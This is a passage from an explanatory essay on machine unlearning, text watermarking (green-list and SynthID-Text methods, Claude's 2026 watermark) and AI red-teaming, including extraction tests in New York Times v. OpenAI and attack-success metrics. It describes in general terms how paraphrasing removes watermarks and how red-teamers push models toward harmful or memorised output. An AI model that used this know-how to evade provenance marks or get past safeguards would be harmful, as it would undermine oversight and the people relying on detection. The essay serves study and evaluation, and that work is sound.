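| Reference | A model retrained without the records | The original work, with a retrained model as supporting evidence at most | Chance on hazardous questions and the original model's scores elsewhere, or a model trained on filtered data |
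| Adversary | An outsider who queries the model, or an auditor with more access | A user who wants passages, or a rights-holder's expert | A person with hostile aims who may be able to retrain the model |
| Test | Membership inference and comparison with retrained models | Attempts to extract text, then a judgement of similarity | Hazardous questions, jailbreaks and the cost of relearning |
| Tolerated failure | The model still gives the answer because other data supports it | The model still knows the facts and ideas in the work | The model shows signs that something is missing, and the original papers may still influence it |

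Untraining fits the privacy column closely. Copyright involves both untraining and unlearning, since Triantafillou and colleagues class the removal of sentences from the Harry Potter books as untraining and the removal of an artist's style as unlearning. Their definition of unlearning describes the target in the last column better than untraining does, but it doesn't cover an adversary who retrains the model.

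### Objections to narrowing the term

Some researchers would keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this as a reasonable compromise if papers using each qualifier must provide a particular kind of evidence. Triantafillou and colleagues are more sceptical of the existing terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because it is unclear whether they describe a method's input or its result. A method given ten papers to unlearn might change nothing in the model, remove only those papers' influence or remove the model's knowledge of a whole field, and "data unlearning" could describe all three.

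Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, show how strict the qualified version could be. They keep the general term but separate data deletion, behavioural suppression, changes to the weights and unlearning across a whole system. They require a claim of removal to specify its target and the parts of the system it covers. The claim passes only if little of the target's influence remains on every route tested, under every attack tested and at every later check, and if other abilities are not damaged too much. Specifying the parts covered matters for AI agents because they can save notes and search document collections. An agent might still have the ten virology papers in its files after the company has removed them from the model.

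Another objection is that a model has forgotten enough if it doesn't answer. Yoon and colleagues agree when exposure is the only concern, but not when using the data was itself wrong or when someone may alter the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) grades unlearning by the attacker it can withstand. Suppressing an answer may stop a person who sends ordinary prompts, while weakening the knowledge inside the model also makes an attack harder for someone with partial access to it.

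The most practical objection to defining unlearning by retraining is that nobody will retrain a leading language model for each request, so the definition describes something companies can't do. Yoon and colleagues reply that the expense of retraining doesn't change the goal, and that a company using a cheaper method should describe what that method achieves. The result on training order strengthens both sides, because it shows that the retrained model is harder to match with the usual methods, which is also a reason not to call their output equivalent to retraining. Yu and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers may need a different definition when nobody knows a model's training history.

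## Watermarking: from proof of ownership to labels on machine-made content

Watermarking has a much longer history than unlearning, which spread from privacy research to copyright and then to weapons in under ten years. For most of that history, people used watermarks to show who had made or owned something. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, traces the word to thirteenth-century Italy, where wires in papermakers' moulds left thin lines in the paper. The lines were visible against the light, and mills used them as trademarks. Since 2022, AI companies have turned to hidden marks to show that a machine helped produce a text, whoever owns it.

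### Marks against piracy

Cox and Miller's *The First 50 Years of Electronic Watermarking* traces the technique to 1954, but most of the early interest came in the 1990s, when copyright owners feared illegal copying. A digital watermark changes a file in ways that people don't notice but a program can read. Hartung and Kutter's *Multimedia Watermarking Techniques* explains that the mark typically records the origin, status or recipient of a work.

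Suppose a studio sends a film to 50 reviewers and hides a different number in each copy. If the film appears online, the studio can read the number to find out whose copy leaked. Hollywood studios traced DVDs this way, and Fernandez adds that marks in cinema screenings could identify the theatre where someone had filmed the screen, and even the seat and time.

The adversary was a pirate who had the file and wanted to remove the mark. A good watermark therefore had to survive any change the pirate made that left the film worth watching. Cox and Miller expected other uses, such as monitoring broadcasts and tracking documents inside companies, to soon overshadow copyright. By Fernandez's count, research on watermarking declined slightly in the 2010s, then grew again as image generators and language models spread.

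Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, describe this return as an inversion. A traditional watermark shows that something is authentic, so it should be hard to forge, while a mark on AI output shows that it is not authentic in that sense, so the mark should be hard to remove. The contrast fits banknotes better than films, because studios also needed marks that were hard to remove. A clearer change is that a studio marks its own film, whereas an AI company marks text that a customer asked for and may regard as their own.

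### The green-list method

In January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to mark text while a model writes it. The model itself stays the same. The method changes only the program that picks each token from the model's list of candidates:

1. The program converts the previous token into a number and uses it to start a random number generator.
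2. The generator divides the model's vocabulary, often 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list. In the simplest case, each list has half the tokens.
3. The program adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. It picks the next token at random, according to the new scores.

The lists change with every token, so no word is always green. Suppose two words fit equally well and only one is green. With δ = 2, the odds of the green word rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, so the model picks it 88% of the time instead of 50%. But suppose the red word originally had a probability of 99.9%, as "Obama" might after "Barack". The green word's probability then rises only from 0.1% to about 0.7%, and the model still nearly always writes "Obama".

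A detector that knows the rule can rebuild the lists from the text and count the green tokens, without running the model. It then calculates a z-score, which measures how far the count is from what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, someone who doesn't know the lists should use about 100 green tokens. The denominator is √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 128 green tokens, z is (128 − 100) ÷ 7.1, or about 4. Unmarked text should reach a score this high only about 3 times in 100,000.

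Marked passages usually score much higher. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test on a small language model, passages of 200 tokens contained an average of 159.5 green ones, and 98.4% of the passages exceeded the threshold of 4. But repetition can cause the detector to flag human writing as marked. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human biographer will use that green pair many times. The researchers propose counting each repeated pair only once.

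### SynthID-Text's tournament

Raising the scores of green words makes them more likely than they would be under the model's own probabilities. Google's SynthID-Text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), can avoid this on average. It draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them.

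Suppose a model has to continue "The weather today was cold and", and the tournament has three rounds. The program draws 2³ = 8 candidates, which can include repeats: "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "windy" once. A secret key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each word in each round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
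| windy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The program pairs the candidates at random. In round 1, "overcast" beats "grey" in two pairs, two copies of "grey" meet, and "overcast" ties with "windy" and is picked at random. That leaves three copies of "overcast" and one of "grey". In round 2, "grey" beats one "overcast", while the other two copies of "overcast" meet. In round 3, "overcast" beats "grey" and becomes the next word.

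To detect the mark, a program with the key recalculates the scores and averages them. "Overcast" scored 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67, while a word chosen without the key would average 0.5. One word isn't enough to show that a text is watermarked, but the difference adds up over a long passage. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, though the later rounds helped less.

After a different four tokens, the scores would be different and "grey" might win. When each match has two competitors, each word wins, on average over the random scores, as often as the model would have chosen it without a watermark. The program also skips the watermark when the same four tokens recur within a response, because the same scores would favour the same words again. The watermark still makes several answers to the same question more alike. Matches with more than two competitors produce a stronger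 watermark but distort the model's choices.

Google tested the non-distorting version on its Gemini chatbot, comparing user ratings for about 20 million responses with and without the mark. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 percentage points between the two groups and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02, both well within what chance could explain. Google has used the method in Gemini since 2024.

### Why predictable text is hard to mark

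Both methods work only when the model has more than one plausible next word. If all eight candidates in the tournament are the same word, that word wins whatever its scores. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, after which the only correct next word is "Mathematica".

Computer code has many places where the next token is almost fixed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard loop, "for (i=0; i<n; i++)", whose first few symbols largely determine the rest, so a human programmer would write the same thing. Forcing other choices could break the program. *Who Wrote this Code?*, a 2023 paper on marking code, therefore limits both the watermark and the detector's count to tokens with plausible alternatives. This protects the code but leaves the detector fewer tokens to count.

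Recited text has the same problem. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the passages their detector missed were often memorised from human writing. A model that recites a novel will therefore leave only a weak watermark in the output that matters most to a publisher. The publisher can still compare the output with the book, but the watermark will add little evidence about which model produced the output. The watermark may also weaken as models improve, because more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, as Dathathri and colleagues point out.

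### Which errors matter most

Watermarks are easier to remove from text than from film, because someone with an AI-written essay can change every sentence and still get a good grade, while a pirate has to keep the film recognisable. The green-list method resists small changes. In a strict version that never allows red tokens, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens out of 1,000 can make at most 400 tokens red, because each change also alters the list for the next token, and the z-score is still 6.3. But paraphrasing the text with another model weakens the watermark substantially, and translation can remove it.

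A student can lose a degree over a false detection, which is worse than a studio losing some evidence because a detector missed its mark. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* how quickly false detections add up when marked text is rare. Suppose a platform checks a million documents, of which 1,000 carry a watermark. A detector that catches 90% of marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 900 marked documents and 999 unmarked ones, so only 47.4% of its flags will be correct. If it still caught 90% of marked documents but had Kirchenbauer and colleagues' false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, it would wrongly flag about 30 documents, and about 97% of its flags would be correct.

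Even a correctly detected watermark can't show who had the ideas, so a lower error rate doesn't help a person who wrote a text and then had a model edit it. OpenAI built a text watermark but decided in 2024 not to release it, partly because even a low rate of false accusations would affect many people. It also worried about stigma for non-native speakers who use AI to help them write.

Susser and colleagues would use watermarks to estimate how much AI content a platform carries, rather than to accuse individuals, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to track a disease. In Phan and colleagues' example, the detector flags 1,899 documents, most of them wrongly. A platform that knows the detector's error rates can still correctly calculate from this count that 0.1% of its documents carry the mark.

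Watermarks can also be forged. Someone who works out the pattern could write a threat or a libel that appears to come from a company's model. Even someone who doesn't know the pattern could add a false sentence to a marked text, and a watermark that survives light editing would still be detectable, whereas a digital signature would no longer verify after any change. Researchers have designed watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

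Film studios wanted to identify the recipient of a copy, but the same ability in a chatbot would let a company track its users. Some text watermarks carry a short message, such as an account number. A company could also give each customer a different key and identify which customer a text came from by checking which key matches. Phan and colleagues note that accepting many keys raises the risk of a false match.

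| Use | What a detected mark suggests | Main adversary | Error with the worst consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a pirated film | Whose copy leaked | A pirate who alters the file | Missing the mark after an attack |
| Labelling AI text | A certain model was probably involved | A user who paraphrases, or a forger | Accusing a human author |
| Detecting use in training | A model learned from the marked work | An AI company that denies the use | Accusing a company that never used the work |

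### Marks that reveal training

The last use in the table is again about copyright. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her work can try membership inference, but it is hard to know how the model would have responded to her work without training on it. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) proposes that, before publication, the author have a language model produce several reworded versions of her text, each with a different green-list watermark. She publishes one and keeps the others private. If a model later assigns consistently higher probability to the published version than to the private ones, this is evidence that it was trained on the published version.

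The private versions replace a retrained model as the comparison, with almost no extra work. But the method can't help with books already in circulation, and a novelist may not want a machine to reword her sentences.

AI companies could use a similar test to support a claim that a competitor had trained on their model's answers. Fernandez found that a language model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up detectable traces of the watermark, an effect he calls radioactivity. Each answer carries only weak evidence, but a training set may contain thousands of them. Developers also want to recognise marked text so that they can keep machine-written material out of their own training data.

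### Proposals for catastrophic risk

Catastrophic-risk research has used watermarking much less than unlearning. *SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content*, a survey by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, gives five reasons to mark AI output: to combat misinformation, detect fraud, deter student cheating, keep AI text out of training data and attribute content to a model. None is specific to weapons or loss of control. Marks on text would be of little use against someone who gets a model's help with a pathogen, because that person has no reason to publish the conversation. The two methods described here are also applied by the code that selects each word, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out.

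The closest proposal is to put marks in DNA. Fernandez mentions work on this from 2002 and 2007, intended to protect intellectual property in genetically modified organisms or to trace infectious agents. In principle, a laboratory that marked its strains could recognise one that had escaped. Someone building a weapon could start from an unmarked strain, so the idea seems better suited to accidents than to attacks. Fernandez treats it as a curiosity and reports no case in which such a mark traced an outbreak.

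He also developed a way to mark a model's weights without further training, to protect a valuable product. This would be close to the original purpose of watermarking, since a company might use the mark to show that a stolen model was its own, although the mark would not stop the thief from using the model.

The connection in policy is stronger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which encouraged the work on unlearning dangerous knowledge, also told agencies to study how to label AI content, including with watermarks. But the order treated these as separate problems, and the Trump administration later revoked it.

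### What lawmakers mean by "AI watermarking"

*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Cornell University, examined 49 American and European policy documents from January 2022 to January 2025. Of these, 43 were bills or laws, and only seven had been enacted. Some documents use "watermark" to mean an invisible pattern, others extend the term to visible labels or information attached to a file, and others use it for any method of tracking where content came from. Five bills use the word without explaining it.

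A Vermont bill defined a watermark as embedded information that is reasonably difficult to remove and lets a consumer check whether content is synthetic. A Pennsylvania bill defined it as a mark placed on an AI-generated image, simulation or video, and required it to cover 30% of the content. The Pennsylvania bill also applied to text, although its definition of a watermark didn't include text. By contrast, the documents use "content provenance" quite consistently to mean information about a work's origin and history.

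"Watermark" therefore works as a boundary object in political debate, much as "unlearning" does in research. Its vagueness lets legislators agree that AI content should carry a mark, but causes trouble when a company has to comply. The 14 bills that put the duty on AI providers require a mark on every output, even though some outputs, such as the answer to "output a single vowel", are too short to contain a hidden one.

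Ten of the documents mention robustness, and none mentions any other technical property. None discusses false accusations or forgery. Of the 14 bills that require a hidden mark, only two acknowledge that somebody has to detect it. A mark that nobody could detect would satisfy a literal reading of the other 12. Seven bills forbid removing marks, and Fábrega and colleagues warn that this could make ordinary image compression illegal, along with research on how well watermarks work.

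Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Recital 133, an explanatory passage, lists watermarks as one possible technique. Publishers have a separate, narrower duty to tell readers when text is AI-generated. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, this duty generally covers text published to inform the public on certain matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it.

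### Claude's watermark in August 2026

The marking duty took effect on August 2, 2026. By then about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet it. Anthropic disclosed that all new Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text, and that users could not turn the watermark off. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it to Europe.

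Anthropic's announcement caused an uproar, although Google had marked Gemini's text for two years with far less public attention. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), a study from Case Western Reserve University, describes the episode as the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to AI watermarking. Users complained that the mark would damage the model's writing, especially its code, and that it secretly carried information about them. Some cancelled their subscriptions. Within a week, more than 10,000 people had endorsed a removal tool on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

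In published research on the method, the mark largely survives light editing but not a thorough rewrite. These results contradict both the critics who called the mark useless because anyone could remove it and those who called it inescapable.

In a post on August 14, Anthropic replied that the watermark had no practical effect on quality, added no hidden characters and used no extra tokens. The watermark can't be applied where code has to be exact, though it can appear in places such as programmers' comments. Anthropic also said that neither the watermark nor its key could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation.

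According to the company, a detected mark can show that Claude was probably involved in a text, but not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it. The mark also doesn't show who owns the text or who is legally responsible for it, whereas the main purpose of copyright marks in the 1990s was to prove ownership.

Anthropic has since extended the watermark to many earlier models. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, warns that the mark may be unreliable for six of them if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

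### Testing the method without the product

Nobody outside Anthropic could compare Claude's output with and without the watermark, so Nemecek and colleagues tested Google's published version on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model 500 open-ended prompts and generated three answers to each. Two answers used the same random seed, one with the watermark and one without. The third had no watermark and a different seed, to show how much answers vary from the seed alone.

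The watermark affected prose no more than a change of seed did. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model, fell by 0.3% on both models, while changing the seed alone moved it by 1.5% on Llama. An AI judge that was not told which answers were marked preferred the marked ones 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, counting ties as half.

They also had the models solve 364 programming problems ten times each:

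| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs with the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Correct programs without it | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Chance that marked code scores higher than unmarked code | 55% | 57% |

The users who worried about code were partly right about Llama, which lost about three percentage points, more than chance would explain. Gemma showed no loss. The larger problem for both models was that the detector could barely recognise marked code. Its scores in the last row are close to the 50% that guessing would give. Between 25% and 31% of the programs had exactly the same text with and without the watermark, and most programs were short. The weak mark in code is therefore mainly a problem for the provider, which has a legal duty to make its output detectable.

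Detection was weak even for prose. The detector found 39% of marked 200-token passages while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones, whereas Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported finding 98.4% at a much stricter threshold. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green-list test used an older, smaller model and a method that distorts word choice, while Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of the scores instead of Google's trained detector. Still, they show how much detection can vary between a favourable test and another setting.

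### Evidence about a method and about a deployment

Nemecek and colleagues insist that results like theirs are evidence about a method, and that a deployment can differ from it. Anthropic may use other settings or switch the watermark off where text is too predictable. Much of the August dispute came from treating one kind of evidence as if it were the other:

| Question | Evidence about the method | What would settle it for Claude |
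|---|---|---|
| Does the mark reduce quality? | No measurable effect on prose, and a small loss on code in one of two models | Matched outputs from Claude with and without the mark |
| Does it add hidden characters or tokens? | Not by design | Inspection by any user, which so far supports Anthropic |
| Can it identify a user? | The published version carries no such information | An independent audit of how Anthropic assigns its keys |
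| Can people remove it? | Paraphrasing weakens it, while light editing usually doesn't | Tests against Anthropic's own detector |

The fear of surveillance is the hardest to settle. If Anthropic gave every customer a separate key, the text would look the same to outsiders as if it used one key for everyone, so neither Anthropic nor its critics can use the text to prove their case. Thudi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about unlearning: no one can tell from a model's finished weights whether a company deleted a record.

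Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the main failure was the lack of any way to check the claims, with the watermark itself a lesser issue. They ask companies to publish matched outputs and their settings, and to offer a detector that gives a score instead of a yes or no. They also propose independent audits of the keys, a common test procedure, and a shared way to submit a text to every provider's detector, all of which require companies to cooperate with outside bodies. A company can produce matched outputs by changing one setting, and Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the settings wouldn't make the mark easier to remove, because successful attacks don't rely on them.

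Outside access has improved somewhat since their study. Anthropic now offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some others, but it still decides who can use it. Google said in a reply on its developer forum that the public had no tool for checking text from its hosted Gemini models. Its detection website covers only images, video and audio, and its released text detector works only for people who run their own models with their own keys.

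## Red-teaming: from war games to safety assurance

Unlearning and watermarking change a model or its output, whereas red-teaming is a way to find out how something fails when an opponent attacks it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions an older parallel, the "Devil's Advocate" whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

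These early exercises tested plans and beliefs. Before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli analysts had agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. After the war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency created a similar unit, the "Red Cell", and a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge their own side's assumptions.

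The National Security Agency brought red-teaming into computer security in the 1980s, when it asked independent evaluators to attack classified systems as a real intruder would. A modern security red team picks a type of adversary and a goal, such as stealing customer records, and may try to reach it by exploiting software, entering the building or deceiving an employee. The team and the system's owner agree on rules of engagement beforehand. If the team finds a weakness, it normally tells the owner and leaves time for a repair before anyone publishes it.

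### How the practice reached AI

The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI (Brundage et al.) urged AI researchers to borrow good practices from computer security. Its main example was red-teaming, which participants at the workshop that led to the report considered clearly valuable. The report kept the term's security meaning, in which experts attack an organisation's systems and practices and a blue team may defend them.

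According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, apart from those who had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make leading language models produce harmful content. Some were children, and many had no programming knowledge.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It gave discriminatory outputs and "undesirable system behaviors" as examples of flaws. This is far broader than the security meaning, because a chatbot can insult someone even when no adversary is involved. The order also required developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security or public health to share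 their red-team results with the government.

The Trump administration revoked the order, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack.

Companies had meanwhile made red-teaming a standard part of their safety reports. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises from the public record:

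- For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, mostly in cybersecurity and in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse of online services.
- Anthropic hired crowdworkers to attack an early version of Claude and published all 38,961 of their attempts. For Claude 2, it looked into risks to national security.
- DeepMind used one language model to attack another, Gopher.
- Microsoft tested Bing Chat over several rounds.
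- The DEF CON event covered models from several companies.

Every exercise exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led a company to withhold its model. The companies may have fixed the problems, though Feffer and colleagues found it hard to tell because reports often left out the details of the fixes. Another possible reason is that employees have an interest in the model's release, while outsiders usually have no power to stop it.

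The results also depend on who does the testing. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to a type of harm that was easy to produce. Risks that need more time or expertise could go untested. In two of the exercises, by contrast, testing lasted six or seven months before release.

### Extracting personal data

A privacy researcher who red-teams a model tests whether an outsider can make it reveal personal data from its training set. The usual measure is the extraction rate, the number of records recovered divided by the number tested. Researchers have shown that such leaks happen in deployed products, including ChatGPT.

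An average success rate can be misleading in privacy red-teaming. If a tester tries to extract 1,000 patient records and recovers two, the rate is 0.2%, but the model has exposed two patients' records and would probably fail the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity.

If the tester recovers none of the 1,000 records, and they were a random sample, the share of extractable records is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, by a standard rule (three divided by the number of trials). In a collection of a million records, that could still be 3,000 people. The limit also applies only to the attacks the tester tried, and a model that never reproduces a record may still be open to membership inference.

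### Use or abuse in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

A copyright owner who tries to make a chatbot recite an article does much the same work as a red team, but without the developer's permission and to prepare a lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its complaint included more than a hundred examples of memorised articles. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI responded by calling this "regurgitation" a "rare bug". In court, OpenAI accused the newspaper of having "hacked" its products, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* still calls the prompting "a clear misuse of our products".

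The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants’ Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024) calls OpenAI's hacking charge "as irrelevant as it is false". The newspaper had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles, and said it needed to do so only because OpenAI did not disclose its training data.

Whether it is fair to test ChatGPT by prompting it with the opening of an old article depends on what the test is meant to prove. Cooper and Grimmelmann's strict definition of a copy allows any means of reconstruction, so under it the fact that ordinary readers don't write such prompts is irrelevant. That fact matters a great deal if the question is whether ChatGPT replaces a newspaper subscription or encourages its users to infringe, so the Times also pointed to reports of people using ChatGPT to get around paywalls.

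By 2026 both sides had experts running tests on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September against the Times and four other groups of news publishers, gives these results:

| Test | Scale | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searches users' conversations for the publishers' articles | 20 million conversations | 24 word-for-word reproductions (0.00012%) |
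| OpenAI's expert asks about randomly chosen articles | 710 articles, over 68,000 answers | No reproductions |
| OpenAI's expert uses adversarial prompts | 19 articles, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the articles' content, on average |
| Experts for three publisher groups try to force reproduction | Over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

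The longest passages the experts identified in these analyses of reproduction rates were 29 and 43 words. OpenAI argues that these results show that reproduction is extremely rare. But at the rate in the first row, the 1.4 billion conversations the Times originally asked to see would include about 1,700 cases, and 2.6% of a million articles is 26,000. A low rate is good evidence about what a typical user does, but much weaker evidence that the model can't reproduce the publishers' work.

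The test that found nothing has the same limit as the privacy example. If one article in 250 were reproducible by such prompts, a random sample of 710 would miss them all about 6% of the time. Asking for 68,000 answers makes the test more likely to catch a reproducible article in the sample, but it doesn't test the articles outside the sample.

The publishers also dispute the sample of conversations. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and replaced millions of the logs the publishers had requested. The publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample at all. If the allegation is right, the count of 24 is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users as a whole.

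The date of a conversation also matters, because OpenAI at some point added a filter to block the recitation of books and news articles. Logs from after the filter was added can't show how often the model would have recited these texts without it. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

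OpenAI also complained of missing evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company asked for the prompts and outputs behind the newspaper's original examples, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on them. The request is reasonable whichever side is right about the law, since the significance of a hundred successes depends on whether they took two hundred attempts or two million.

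The court may not have to decide what counts as normal use. The publishers' motion covers only training, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in early November that the parties were still waiting for a ruling.

### Real help towards a weapon

Catastrophic-risk researchers ask whether a person could get closer to building a weapon with a model than without one. Many red-teaming exercises instead use an easier measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get a model to give an answer it should refuse.

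This rate depends heavily on whether testers measure success per attempt or over many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a paper could honestly report either number.

A high attack success rate doesn't show that the answers are dangerous. Feffer and colleagues note that researchers routinely test models by asking how to build a bomb, although related information is available on Wikipedia and in popular fiction. Developers have said their models should refuse such requests, so an answer shows that the safeguard is weak, but not that the person who asked has gained anything.

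To measure the gain, researchers need a control group. They give one group the model and the usual resources, give a similar group only the usual resources, and compare how many people in each complete a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. The result also depends on who takes part. Experts can tell whether an answer is accurate but may already know it, while novices have more to learn but may fail at the laboratory work however good the advice is.

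Suppose 12 of 50 novices succeed with the model and 8 of 50 without it. The gain is 8 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +24 points. A company could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant gain, even though the results are compatible with a large one. A biosecurity agency would want to know the largest gain the study could have missed.

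| | Extraction rate | Attack success rate | Gain over a control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Items recovered ÷ items tested | Forbidden answers ÷ attempts | Success rate with the model − success rate without it |
| Mainly used for | Privacy and copyright | Refusals and filters | Weapons and other dangerous tasks |
| A high result may still mean little if | The text was already public or its use is lawful | The answers are wrong or easy to find elsewhere | The substitute task is much easier than the real one |
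| "Nothing found" supports | A limit on leaks by the attacks tested, if the sample was random | The safeguards withstood those attempts | Any gain was probably smaller than the study could detect |

A finding of "nothing" also applies only to the version tested, which is a serious limitation for open-weight models. Secrecy is a further problem. Anthropic did not publish the specifics of its national-security findings on Claude 2 because it considered them too sensitive. That is understandable, but it means outsiders cannot judge how hard the testers tried.

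### Evidence that the term is unsettled

Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks. They divided the risks into "dissentive" ones, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what is harmful, and "consentive" ones, such as leaked private data, where they agree. Of the papers, 69 studied only dissentive risks, 19 only consentive risks, 14 both and 2 neither. Feffer and colleagues worry that developers spend too much effort on outputs that are acceptable in some contexts, and mention a model that refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

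The division works less well across the three communities. The review treats leaked training data as unacceptable in any situation, but copyright law can permit a quotation from a book in the training data. It also classes questions about bombs as dissentive, and catastrophic-risk researchers would probably object to that.

The papers also differ in what they assume the adversary can do. In some, the adversary can only type prompts, while in others the adversary can tamper with the training data or run a version of the model without safety training. A model could pass the first kind of test and fail the second, and researchers would call both tests red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater".

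Their remedy is a list of questions for anyone who commissions an exercise. For the biosecurity agency worried about virology, these would include:

- **Before the exercise:** Which version of the model will the team test, and with which safeguards? What specific help is the team looking for, and how much risk is acceptable? Who is on the team, and why? What would count as success?
- **During it:** How much time, computing power and access does the team have, and does this match what a real adversary would have?
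- **Afterwards:** Who sees the report? What did the exercise cost? Who is responsible for the fixes, and how will anyone check that they work?

The question about acceptable risk is probably the most useful, because it forces the agency to decide before the test what result would stop a release.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) used another team's systematic review to compare 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on security red-teaming, sorting the work by stage. None of the AI papers reported planning the engagement with the system's owner, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or breaking into its ordinary software. All of the AI papers, but none of the security papers, reported attacking an AI component.

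The two literatures therefore hardly overlap, although a real attacker would use whichever weakness was easiest to exploit. This comparison covers only published papers, and a company may plan its exercises carefully without writing about it.

Sinha and colleagues want to merge the two practices by making AI red-teaming a specialised branch of security red-teaming. AI teams would gain rules of engagement, realistic adversaries and disclosure procedures, while security teams would gain experience with flaws that nobody knows how to repair. A small code change fixes many software bugs, but image classifiers are still easy to fool after more than a decade of research.

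Opponents of a merger think AI systems differ in kind from other software and need their own disclosure centres and reward schemes for reporting flaws. They fear that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that adversaries don't care which part of a system is AI. Their argument is convincing for data theft, but less so for a model that gives harmful advice to a user who never meant to attack it. For such harms, Sinha and colleagues themselves would bring in psychologists or virologists.

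### People, values and whole systems

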